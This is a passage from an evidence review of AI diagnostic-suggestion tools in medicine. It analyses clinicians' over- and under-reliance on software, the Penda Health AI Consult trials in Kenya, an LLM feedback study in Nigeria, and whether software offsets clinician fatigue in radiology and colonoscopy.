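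The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). The pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120. This probably overstates how often pathologists deferred to the program, because in 81 of those 93 the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without it. The pathologist had been right alone in only 34 of the 120 readings, and in 22 of those was also right with the program.

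The detailed counts allow the same accounting as for CORA. By contrast, the dermatologists in the experiment by Küper, Lodde and colleagues largely ignored a program's ratings of skin lesions.

| | CORA | Lung pathology | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong, software right (*p*) | 23.2% | 15.1% | 25.9% |
| Clinician right, software wrong (*q*) | 6.5% | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| Relative AI reliance | 64.3% | 59.3% | 10.0% |
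| Relative self-reliance | 64.6% | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Break-even value of *q* / *p* | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Actual value of *q* / *p* | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Change in accuracy from the formula, in points | 12.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |

All three groups of clinicians became more accurate, but they all lost more accuracy by rejecting correct suggestions than by following wrong ones. In the lung trial, pathologists stayed wrong in 324 readings where the program was right, and switched from a correct answer to the program's wrong one in 12. This supports the view that under-reliance is the bigger problem when the software is considerably more accurate than its users, at least if each answer counts equally.

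The skin-lesion results also show that high self-reliance does not prove good judgement. The dermatologists' self-reliance was high because they rarely changed their answers, and they were slightly more likely to give up a right answer (14%) than to correct a wrong one (10%). They gained from the program only because it was much more accurate than they were.

The lung trial's rates are less reliable than CORA's because the unaided diagnosis came from a separate reading weeks earlier or later, and pathologists sometimes change their diagnosis when they reread a difficult slide. Of the 32 diagnoses that were right without the program and wrong with it, 20 occurred when the program's prediction was right, so the program is very unlikely to have caused those errors. Some of the apparent corrections were probably also due to chance.

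### Better estimates, worse decisions

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with a program's estimate beside each image. Their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, but the decisions that depended on their estimates got worse.

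Pathologists make these estimates partly to check whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Rosbach and colleagues used the 25% threshold for one common method and counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side. Of 560 assessments, the program's advice led participants to correct 29 wrong ones and abandon 38 right ones. A ten-second limit on half of the images did not change how often participants abandoned a right assessment.

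An estimate can move closer to the truth and still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose 22% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, which is too few for testing. A pathologist who estimates 12% is off by 10 points but correctly rejects the sample. If the program then suggests 30% and the pathologist moves to 27%, the error falls to 5 points, but the estimate is now above the minimum and the laboratory tests the sample.

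Overestimates are more dangerous because a test on too little tumour DNA can miss a mutation that is present, and doctors may then choose the wrong treatment with unwarranted confidence. Rosbach and colleagues note that underestimates can also cause problems, but generally less serious ones.

The paper reports the 38 lost assessments as an automation bias rate of 7%. That rate is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the program was right, so it isn't comparable with the 35% of right answers that CORA's users gave up when CORA was wrong. The program also made substantial errors on about half of the images, many of which came from collections it had not been trained on. A more accurate program would have made fewer errors that could mislead its users. As in the lung trial, some of the changes may be ordinary variation between two readings.

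### Radiographers and a simulated clinic

Even a poor program can produce a net gain. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose a program that had performed well on its test images but badly on hospital X-rays. It was right about only 12 of the study's 21 arm and hand examinations. Fifty-four student and 40 qualified radiographers each looked for abnormalities in up to three examinations, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the program, and finally saw its diagnosis. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the program was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong.

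The size of the gain is doubtful. Participants gave their first answers about single images and their final answers about the whole examination. A fracture may be visible from one angle and not from another, so some participants may have improved simply by considering all the images together. More than 40% of participants used a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to finding hairline fractures.

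*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested suggestions in a setting closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM, based on 40 difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a "copilot" displayed possible diagnoses based on the conversation as it went on. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the diagnosis they listed first, the gain was 9.2 points and not statistically significant.

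Neither reliance rate can be measured here, because the suggestions appeared before the doctors had settled on an answer. But the copilot also produced suggestions in the other 120 consultations, where the doctors couldn't see them, so visible and hidden suggestions can be compared. When the copilot's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if it was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. Some symptoms evidently lead doctors and the software to the same wrong diagnosis. Attributing all 29 matches to the copilot would therefore greatly overstate its influence, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (*P* = .09).

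When the copilot was wrong, showing its suggestions increased doctors' agreement with it by about 16 percentage points. If it was right in all the remaining consultations, showing its suggestions increased agreement in those by about 18 points, from 47 of 73 to 73 of 89. On these rough figures, wrong suggestions swayed the doctors almost as much as correct ones, and the doctors benefited because correct ones were more common.

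There are reasons to treat the gain with caution. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot. The doctors had no access to reference works, so the gain is measured against doctors who couldn't look anything up. The estimates also changed before publication. *A Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the abstract submitted to the journal in June 2026, reported a gain of 15.3 points and a statistically significant increase in following wrong suggestions. The version published in September, also based on 260 consultations, reported a smaller gain and no significant increase.

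### When the lost answers are the dangerous ones

The formula treats every diagnosis as equally important. In the CORA study, physicians corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, or 4.8 corrections for each new error. The suggestions would still do more harm than good if the average new error did more than 4.8 times as much harm as the average corrected error would have done. That could happen if most of the corrections were to mild rashes and the new errors included a few melanomas. Multiple-choice questions can't settle this, because the answers don't affect anyone's health.

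With the program's help, the student radiographers' accuracy rose by 4.4 points overall but fell by 3.4 points on the examinations that contained an abnormality. It rose by 10.1 points on the normal examinations, which outnumbered the abnormal ones 12 to 9. In an emergency department, this pattern would mean fewer false alarms and more missed fractures. The overall figure hides the fall, although the fall is small and comes from only 64 final answers, so it may not be real. The qualified radiographers, by contrast, improved by 16.4 points on the abnormal examinations and hardly at all on the normal ones.

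In the copilot study, doctors did 43.9 points better with the copilot on the hardest quarter of cases but 7.7 points worse on the easiest quarter. Easy cases can still be serious, since a typical heart attack is easy to diagnose and the patient may die if a suggestion leads the doctor to reject that diagnosis. However, Cusacovich and colleagues defined an easy case as one that the doctors without the copilot had got right. Some of those doctors will have been lucky, so the doctors with the copilot would look worse by comparison even if it had no effect. Sorting cases this way also exaggerates the benefit on hard ones.

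New errors may also be harder for colleagues to catch. In the lung trial, agreement between the eight pathologists rose from 0.55 to 0.76 with the program, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Guo and colleagues present this as a benefit, and it mostly is, because the pathologists agreed on more correct diagnoses. But they also mostly agreed with the program when it was wrong. A hospital that relies on a second pathologist to catch mistakes would be less protected if both pathologists had seen the same wrong prediction.

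*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes a hospital emergency department that switched its fracture software on and off on alternate days. Doctors had to revise the diagnosis the following day in 15 of 262 examinations with the software (5.7%) and 35 of 405 without it (8.6%). The revision changed the child's treatment in one case with the software and eight without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the errors that affected treatment didn't increase while the total fell. These are net results, so they don't show whether the software caused any mistakes that the doctors would have avoided alone.

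### Measuring both rates in real use

Researchers could largely settle the dispute for a given program by measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance while clinicians use it on ordinary patients and it makes its usual number of mistakes. Experiments with many planted errors, such as the one by Dratsch and colleagues, can't provide these rates, because clinicians may behave quite differently when they see an error once a month than when they see one every few minutes.

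The values of *p* and *q* also have to come from the place where clinicians will use the software. In the lung study, the program predicted from the main tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It did this very well on stored cases, with an area under the curve of 0.975. In consecutive new patients at the same hospital the figure was 0.849, and the program wrongly predicted spread in 95 of the 300 patients who had none. The pathologists' trial didn't include this task. If it had, the pathologists would have had many more opportunities to follow a wrong prediction.

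The main practical obstacle to measuring self-reliance is that good software is rarely wrong when the clinician is right. The lung trial's 5,264 assisted readings included only 34 such cases, so even if all the readings were independent, the rate of self-reliance could be from about 48% to 79%. Measuring it to within 5 percentage points would take about 350 such cases, or more than 50,000 readings at the same error rate. Breast screening trials are already that large, but in MASAI the radiologists saw the risk score before the scan, so there was no unaided answer to compare with the final one.

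A hospital could have clinicians record a provisional diagnosis before the suggestion appears. This would take some extra time and change how they work, since people may be more reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down. Where suggestions have to appear during the examination, as in colonoscopy, researchers could hide them in a random share of cases and compare the results, as the copilot study did. This gives the net effect and an estimate of how often wrong suggestions change a diagnosis, without requiring a first answer from each clinician. In either design, someone would have to record how serious each error was and establish the true diagnosis independently of the software, including for patients whom both the clinician and the software had cleared.

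## Do better diagnoses on paper mean fewer harmed patients?

Most studies so far have measured whether clinicians reached the right answer, not whether their patients fared better. A correct diagnosis may not change the treatment, and many patients recover whatever the diagnosis. Researchers have tested the link between diagnosis and patient outcomes most directly with AI Consult, a program that Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built into its patient records. In one large study, reviewers found fewer errors in the records when clinicians had the program. In a later randomised trial, researchers could not show that fewer patients stayed ill or came to harm.

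### How AI Consult checks a visit

Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see most of Penda's patients without a doctor present. Each time one of them finishes part of the record (the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the program sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda's instructions to the model include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of what deserves a warning. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the three colours:

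- Green means no concern, and the clinician sees only a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

In one case, a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a two-year-old who had been vomiting. The child's blood test showed anaemia, which the clinician had not mentioned. A red warning appeared, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. The warning did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, although a rapid test for the usual bacterium was negative.

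### Fewer errors in the records

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the program to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work mostly at Penda and OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits. They had 108 independent physicians rate the records of 5,666 of those visits, without telling the physicians which clinicians had the program. The physicians scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

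After a month in which clinicians got used to the program, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between pairs was only 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. Clinicians with the program wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, and a physician may give the same treatment a better score when the note explains it.

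Korom and colleagues also had LLMs rate the records. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the larger reduction could be because an LLM had already checked the notes through AI Consult. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, according to its *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

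Patients reported little difference. When Penda's staff phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the program were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The gap could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

Staff also filed 12 safety reports, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. Two of these patients died. One, in the group without AI, was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The program had produced several red warnings, but it was running invisibly for research, so the clinician could not see them. The other, in the AI group, was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen. The program had recommended giving oxygen, but warnings did not appear reliably in those first weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues plausibly consider both deaths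 potentially preventable, but two cases judged in hindsight are not enough to establish that the program saves lives.

### The randomised trial

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended, and its results appeared in 2026. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

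Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. "Treatment failure" meant that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events, also without knowing the patient's group.

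| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 | |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The physicians also rated the appropriateness of diagnoses and treatment plans in 2,000 of the records, and the program clearly improved these ratings. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36) and 71% higher for the treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). This does not mean that clinicians got 74% more diagnoses right.

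### Why the failure rates and the odds ratio disagree

A slightly larger share of patients failed treatment with the program, yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 indicates lower odds of failure with it. The odds ratio calculated directly from the patient counts is 1.08. The two ratios most likely differ because the groups had very different mixes of clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, not patients, and the Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585.

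An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The program reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but total failures are higher with the program because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures are common. A statistical model that adjusts for clinic largely removes this distortion.

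The model also allows for differences between clinicians. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one clinical officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 different officers. A busy clinician with unusually many failures therefore has less influence on the adjusted ratio than on the raw total, where every failure counts equally.

Agweyu and colleagues do not report failure rates by clinic or clinician, so outsiders cannot check how much either factor contributed. Their estimates favoured the program at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one.

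The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but its interval includes 1, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. It does not mention that the AI group had eight more failures than the other group.

### What the trial could detect

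The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That would be a large effect for advice that clinicians can ignore, and the confidence interval makes it unlikely. The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more.

Detecting smaller benefits requires far more patients. Under the trial's assumptions, researchers would need roughly 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

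The control group may also have benefited from earlier use of the program. In the first study, the share of visits in which a clinician's first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among those who had AI Consult, which suggests they learned to avoid some mistakes. The trial started almost immediately afterwards in the same network, so some clinicians in its control group had probably just used the program for 11 weeks. If they kept what they had learned, the trial underestimates the program's benefit.

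Rare harms are even harder to detect than small benefits. The reviewers did not attribute any serious event to the program, but if its advice seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, a group of 4,693 patients would still have a 39% chance of including no such case. At that rate, the program would seriously harm about 80 people a year at Penda, which has about 400,000 visits annually. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, calls the tool safe. Agweyu and colleagues also call it safe, but they add that the trial was too small to detect rare severe events and does not establish that care is equally safe with the program.

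### Most patients recover anyway

One explanation for the gap between records and outcomes is that most primary care patients get better even if the clinician makes a mistake. In the first Penda study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet about 96% of the patients reached by phone eight days later said they felt better. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's release that even real improvements in reasoning may change outcomes only slightly when so many conditions clear up on their own. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, who might have been harmed most by an error.

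Some errors would never show up as treatment failures. In the first study, an antibiotic prescribed without a reason in the record received the lowest treatment score. Avoiding needless antibiotics spares patients side effects and slows the spread of resistant bacteria, but a child with a cold recovers with or without them. Better prescribing could also lead to more return visits. Patients in the first study who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicine they wanted.

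Other benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose who seemed to have a cold. A yellow warning about his heart rate prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the warning, she says, the boy would have gone home. If his cold had then cleared up within 14 days, a trial like this one would have recorded no treatment failure.

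### Better notes or better care

A less favourable explanation is that the program improved what clinicians wrote more than what they did. The trial offers some support for this, because the researchers found no clear improvement in the decisions they could check against measurements in the record. Clinicians made the right decision about antibiotics for 42% of feverish patients with the program and 46% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the program and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the antibiotic comparison covers only 315 patients. But average spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, so the program probably did change some prescriptions.

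The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two clinics examined patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from an LLM. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The physician then compared the two versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which.

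The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of 660 patients and said that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans for 450 patients, and the error rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. Missing diagnoses were as common as before. Missing medicines became slightly less common, but the health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

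Three academic physicians who only read the notes reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, and their ratings imply an error rate about 16 points lower after the LLM's feedback. The physicians who had examined those same patients found a reduction of 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The academic physicians may have been right. They had more training, and most of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom they valued the LLM's extra recommendations more highly. The 59 cases were also not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases where the examining physician saw a large potential harm or a large difference between the two plans.

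Laboratory results, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of a note, agree more with the examining physicians' view. After the feedback, health workers ordered unnecessary malaria tests for 48% of patients, down from 52%. But unnecessary tests rose from 7% to 11% of patients for urinary infections and from 8% to 13% for anaemia. The health workers did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

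The Nigerian study measured the quality of plans that nobody carried out, so it provides no direct evidence about patients' health. The LLM's feedback also came after the health worker had drafted a complete plan, whereas AI Consult can prompt a clinician to examine the patient again, as it did with the infant's heart. Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat higher ratings from people who read the notes as proof of better care.

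### Warnings that clinicians did not act on

A third possibility is that the program's advice was good but clinicians didn't follow it enough. In the Kenyan trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

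The panel objected to 716 responses, but clinicians disregarded the advice completely in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 the clinician had followed at least some of it. Most of the problem seems to have been partial compliance. A clinician might add a missing diagnosis to the record but not change the treatment, which would improve the record without helping the patient.

This looks like under-reliance, but the panel worked from records, and some clinicians may have had good reasons that it could not see. A patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it. The program can also fail to account for what a clinician has written. In Penda's survey, one clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. Some red warnings concern only missing entries, such as vital signs, and ignoring those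 warnings may not harm the patient.

The first study suggests that acting on warnings reduces errors, at least in the records. In the first month, clinicians with the program left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who could not see the warnings. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the rate fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. Penda was also improving the program in the first month, so coaching may not account for all of the gains. Even with most warnings resolved, patients did not report a clear benefit.

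All three explanations probably contributed. Recovery without correct treatment best explains why so many errors on paper led to so few treatment failures. But it cannot explain why decisions about antibiotics and blood pressure also failed to improve, because those decisions do not depend on how the illness turns out.

### Trials that could settle the question

Few trials of diagnostic suggestions have measured what happens to patients. Funders may reward novelty and technical performance over evidence of clinical benefit, the researchers Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argue, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*. In breast screening, MASAI counted interval cancers, which is a closer measure of patient harm than a detection rate but does not measure deaths. PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the Kenyan trial, has also launched a smaller one in Nigeria, where health workers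 without internet access can phone an AI hotline, according to GeekWire.

A trial in sicker patients could detect a benefit with far fewer participants. If 20% of patients normally die, deteriorate or return to hospital, researchers would need a little over 3,000 patients to detect a fall to 15%, under the Kenyan trial's assumptions. They would need roughly 40,000 to detect the same proportional fall from 2%. The result might not apply to patients with minor illnesses such as colds, but it would show whether better diagnoses prevent harm where errors are most dangerous.

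For ordinary primary care, researchers would need a very large trial with months or years of follow-up. They could measure blood pressure, anaemia, hospital admissions and deaths without relying on what clinicians wrote. They should also balance the two groups within each clinic, so the result depends less on statistical adjustment.

Researchers could learn more from each patient by also running the program in the control group but hiding its warnings from clinicians, as Penda did in its first study. They could then compare the patients in each group whose first notes triggered a red warning, since these patients are the most likely to benefit. This comparison would be imperfect because clinicians who see the warnings gradually learn to avoid triggering them, which changes which patients are flagged. But it would leave out thousands of patients for whom the program had nothing to correct.

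## Do suggestions prevent the errors of tired clinicians?

Software analyzes the last scan of a night shift exactly as it does the first, which its supporters consider one of its main advantages. Their argument requires that fatigue (reduced alertness after work or lost sleep) causes diagnostic errors and that suggestions prevent those errors in particular. A program that helped doctors find one more adenoma for every ten patients, whatever the hour, would be useful, but tired doctors would still miss more than rested ones.

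### Errors late in the shift

*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (Patel et al., 2020) reports errors made in ordinary practice. At one US hospital, 32 radiologists who had finished their basic training read 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis outside normal working hours. Senior radiologists reviewed each scan within ten hours, and a disagreement counted as an error if it affected the patient's care. *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* (Yee, 2020) gives the error rates for each half of the day shift.

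| Time of reading | Scans with an error |
|---|---|
| 7 am to noon | 1.1% |
| Noon to 6 pm | 2.6% |
| Whole day shift | 44 of 2,195 (2.0%) |
| 6 pm to midnight | 115 of 4,537 (2.5%) |
| Midnight to 7 am | 125 of 3,358 (3.7%) |
| Whole night shift | 240 of 7,895 (3.0%) |

The error rate more than doubled within the day shift, so the number of hours at work seems to matter as well as the time of day. At the daytime rate, the radiologists would still have made about 158 of the 240 errors they made at night, so most of those errors were not due to working at night. Some of the other 82 may not have been either, since patients who need a scan at 3 am may be harder to diagnose than those who come in on a weekend morning.

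Other researchers have found a similar rise. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study in which trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch made major errors in 2% of their readings in the last two hours, compared with 1% before that. In a much larger study, of 2.9 million examinations, major errors were more common in longer shifts, on busier days and towards the end of a shift.

Errors do not always rise at night. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department where seniors corrected slightly fewer reports at night than during the day. The juniors had less work at night (about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 during the day). They worked shifts of no more than 12 hours, with 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after.

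In experiments, everyone reads the same images, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review three experiments by Krupinski and colleagues on the effect of a day's work. Forty radiologists and trainees looked for broken bones before and after a normal working day, and their accuracy, measured by area under the curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. When 44 readers looked for small growths in the lungs, the trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, but the fully qualified radiologists did no worse. In the third experiment, radiologists who had worked for eight hours found major fractures as well as a rested group did.

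A night shift had a larger effect. Hanna and colleagues had 12 radiologists and trainees read bone X-rays twice, and their accuracy was 0.926 in the daytime session and 0.806 after a night shift. According to AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance*, the daytime session followed a nine-hour working day, and the other took place on the morning after a nine-hour night shift. The readers had worked equally long before both sessions, so the difference probably comes from lost sleep or the body clock. With only 12 readers, the size of the difference is uncertain.

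In breast screening, fatigue seems to produce false alarms more than missed cancers. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that English readers were about 7% more likely to recall a woman if they read her mammogram between 5 pm and 1 am, but they found cancers at the same rate at all hours. The Hospitalist covered an American study of more than 97,000 mammograms, in which less experienced radiologists raised more false alarms the longer they had been working that day. If fatigue mainly causes false alarms, a program that only points out missed cancers would not address the main problem.

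### Conflicting results from colonoscopy

Colonoscopy takes physical skill as well as attention, so it might be more vulnerable to fatigue. Two large studies of fatigue in colonoscopy appear to contradict each other. In *Endoscopist Fatigue Estimates and Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection in a Large Community-Based Setting*, Lee, Jensen and colleagues analysed 76,445 colonoscopies by 126 doctors at Kaiser Permanente in California. Doctors found adenomas just as often late in the day as early. For colonoscopies done after the highest number of earlier procedures that day, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.99 times those for the day's first procedure (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.04). Adjusting for how demanding the earlier procedures were did not change the result.

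Marcondes, Gourevitch and colleagues (2018), in *Adenoma Detection Rate Falls at the End of the Day*, found a decline in adenoma detection among 86,624 colonoscopies by 131 doctors. The detection rate was 29.9% for a doctor's first four colonoscopies of the day, 30.2% for the next four and 27.2% from the ninth onwards.

Both results could be right, because few of the Kaiser doctors may have worked long enough for detection to suffer. They performed a median of only six procedures a day, according to Healio's *Endoscopist fatigue does not affect adenoma detection rate for colonoscopy* (2017), and Marcondes and colleagues also found no decline over the first eight colonoscopies. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusion to the workloads they observed.

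Even the decline after the eighth colonoscopy may not be due to fatigue. Doctors look for adenomas mainly while withdrawing the camera, which took 11.6 minutes in the first colonoscopy of the day but 9.6 in the ninth. Marcondes and colleagues think the doctors were probably rushing to finish.

### Why the clock is a poor measure of fatigue

Most of these studies measure the time of day, the length of the shift or the number of earlier patients. *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (2023) points out that these are causes of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. A doctor on a run of night shifts may have slept well all week, while one starting a first day shift may have been awake half the night.

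The doctor's schedule matters too. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a comparison in which doctors who had also worked in the morning found fewer adenomas in afternoon colonoscopies, but doctors who worked only half a day showed no afternoon decline. A study that mixed the two groups would underestimate the effect of a full day's work.

Other things besides fatigue also change over the day. Patients with different symptoms may get different appointment times, and doctors may hurry before lunch. Some doctors need a few procedures to warm up, which makes their first hour look worse. *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* cites a study of over 100,000 colonoscopies in which doctors were more likely to find advanced growths in the afternoon. Fatigue is unlikely to have helped them find more growths, so something else probably explains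 that result.

Researchers could measure fatigue more directly with questionnaires or reaction-time tests, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found very little research on whether the scores predict missed diagnoses. In the reader experiments, tired groups often did worse, but nobody checked whether the most tired radiologists made the most mistakes.

*Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* proposes another measure, a model that uses the wording of a doctor's notes to estimate how many of the past seven days the doctor has worked. The paper argues that the model detects fatigue in general, even though its training data contained only workdays. If that is right, hospitals could estimate fatigue without giving doctors extra work.

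### The Wuhan colonoscopy trials

The most direct evidence that software can prevent a decline in clinicians' performance during the day comes from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*. They reanalysed two randomised trials at a hospital in Wuhan, China, with 1,780 colonoscopies in total. They divided each half of the working day into an early session (colonoscopies ending between 8 and 11 am or between 1 and 3 pm) and a late session (those ending between 11 am and 1 pm or between 3 and 5 pm).

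The hospital had developed two programs. One marks possible polyps on the screen, as in other colonoscopy trials. The other monitors how fast the doctor withdraws the camera and warns when the camera has slipped past part of the bowel. It gives feedback only on how the doctor examines the bowel, so it does not make diagnostic suggestions. The first trial compared the monitor with no software. The second trial had four groups: no software, polyp marks, the monitor, and both programs.

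| Colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 13.73% (49 of 357) | 5.70% (15 of 263) |
| Any software | 22.95% (157 of 684) | 22.06% (105 of 476) |
| Polyp marks only | 25.30% (42 of 166) | 14.71% (15 of 102) |
| Withdrawal monitor only | 19.48% (68 of 349) | 20.00% (55 of 275) |
| Both programs | 27.81% (47 of 169) | 35.35% (35 of 99) |

From early to late sessions, the detection rate fell by more than half without software but hardly changed with it. After adjustment, software multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 1.60 in early sessions (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.34) and by 3.81 in late ones (2.10 to 6.91). A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that the larger benefit in late sessions is unlikely to be due to chance.

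However, the overall result does not hold for polyp marks alone, because detection with them still fell by more than 10 percentage points in late sessions. Lu and colleagues report that this fall was not statistically significant (*P* = .08), but the group was small, so this does not show that detection held steady. Doctors with the marks did find more adenomas in late sessions than doctors without software, so the marks may well have helped, but only the groups with the withdrawal monitor showed no decline.

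This pattern would make sense if the doctors were hurrying. Without software, they found adenomas in 17.1% of colonoscopies that ended between 10 and 11 am, 3.0% between noon and 1 pm, 8.7% between 1 and 2 pm, and none of the 54 between 4 and 5 pm. Detection was lowest just before lunch and just before the end of the day, when doctors have the most reason to hurry. A program that tells them to slow down would help most at those times. But tiredness that a lunch break relieves could produce the same pattern, and the hourly numbers are too small to tell the two explanations apart.

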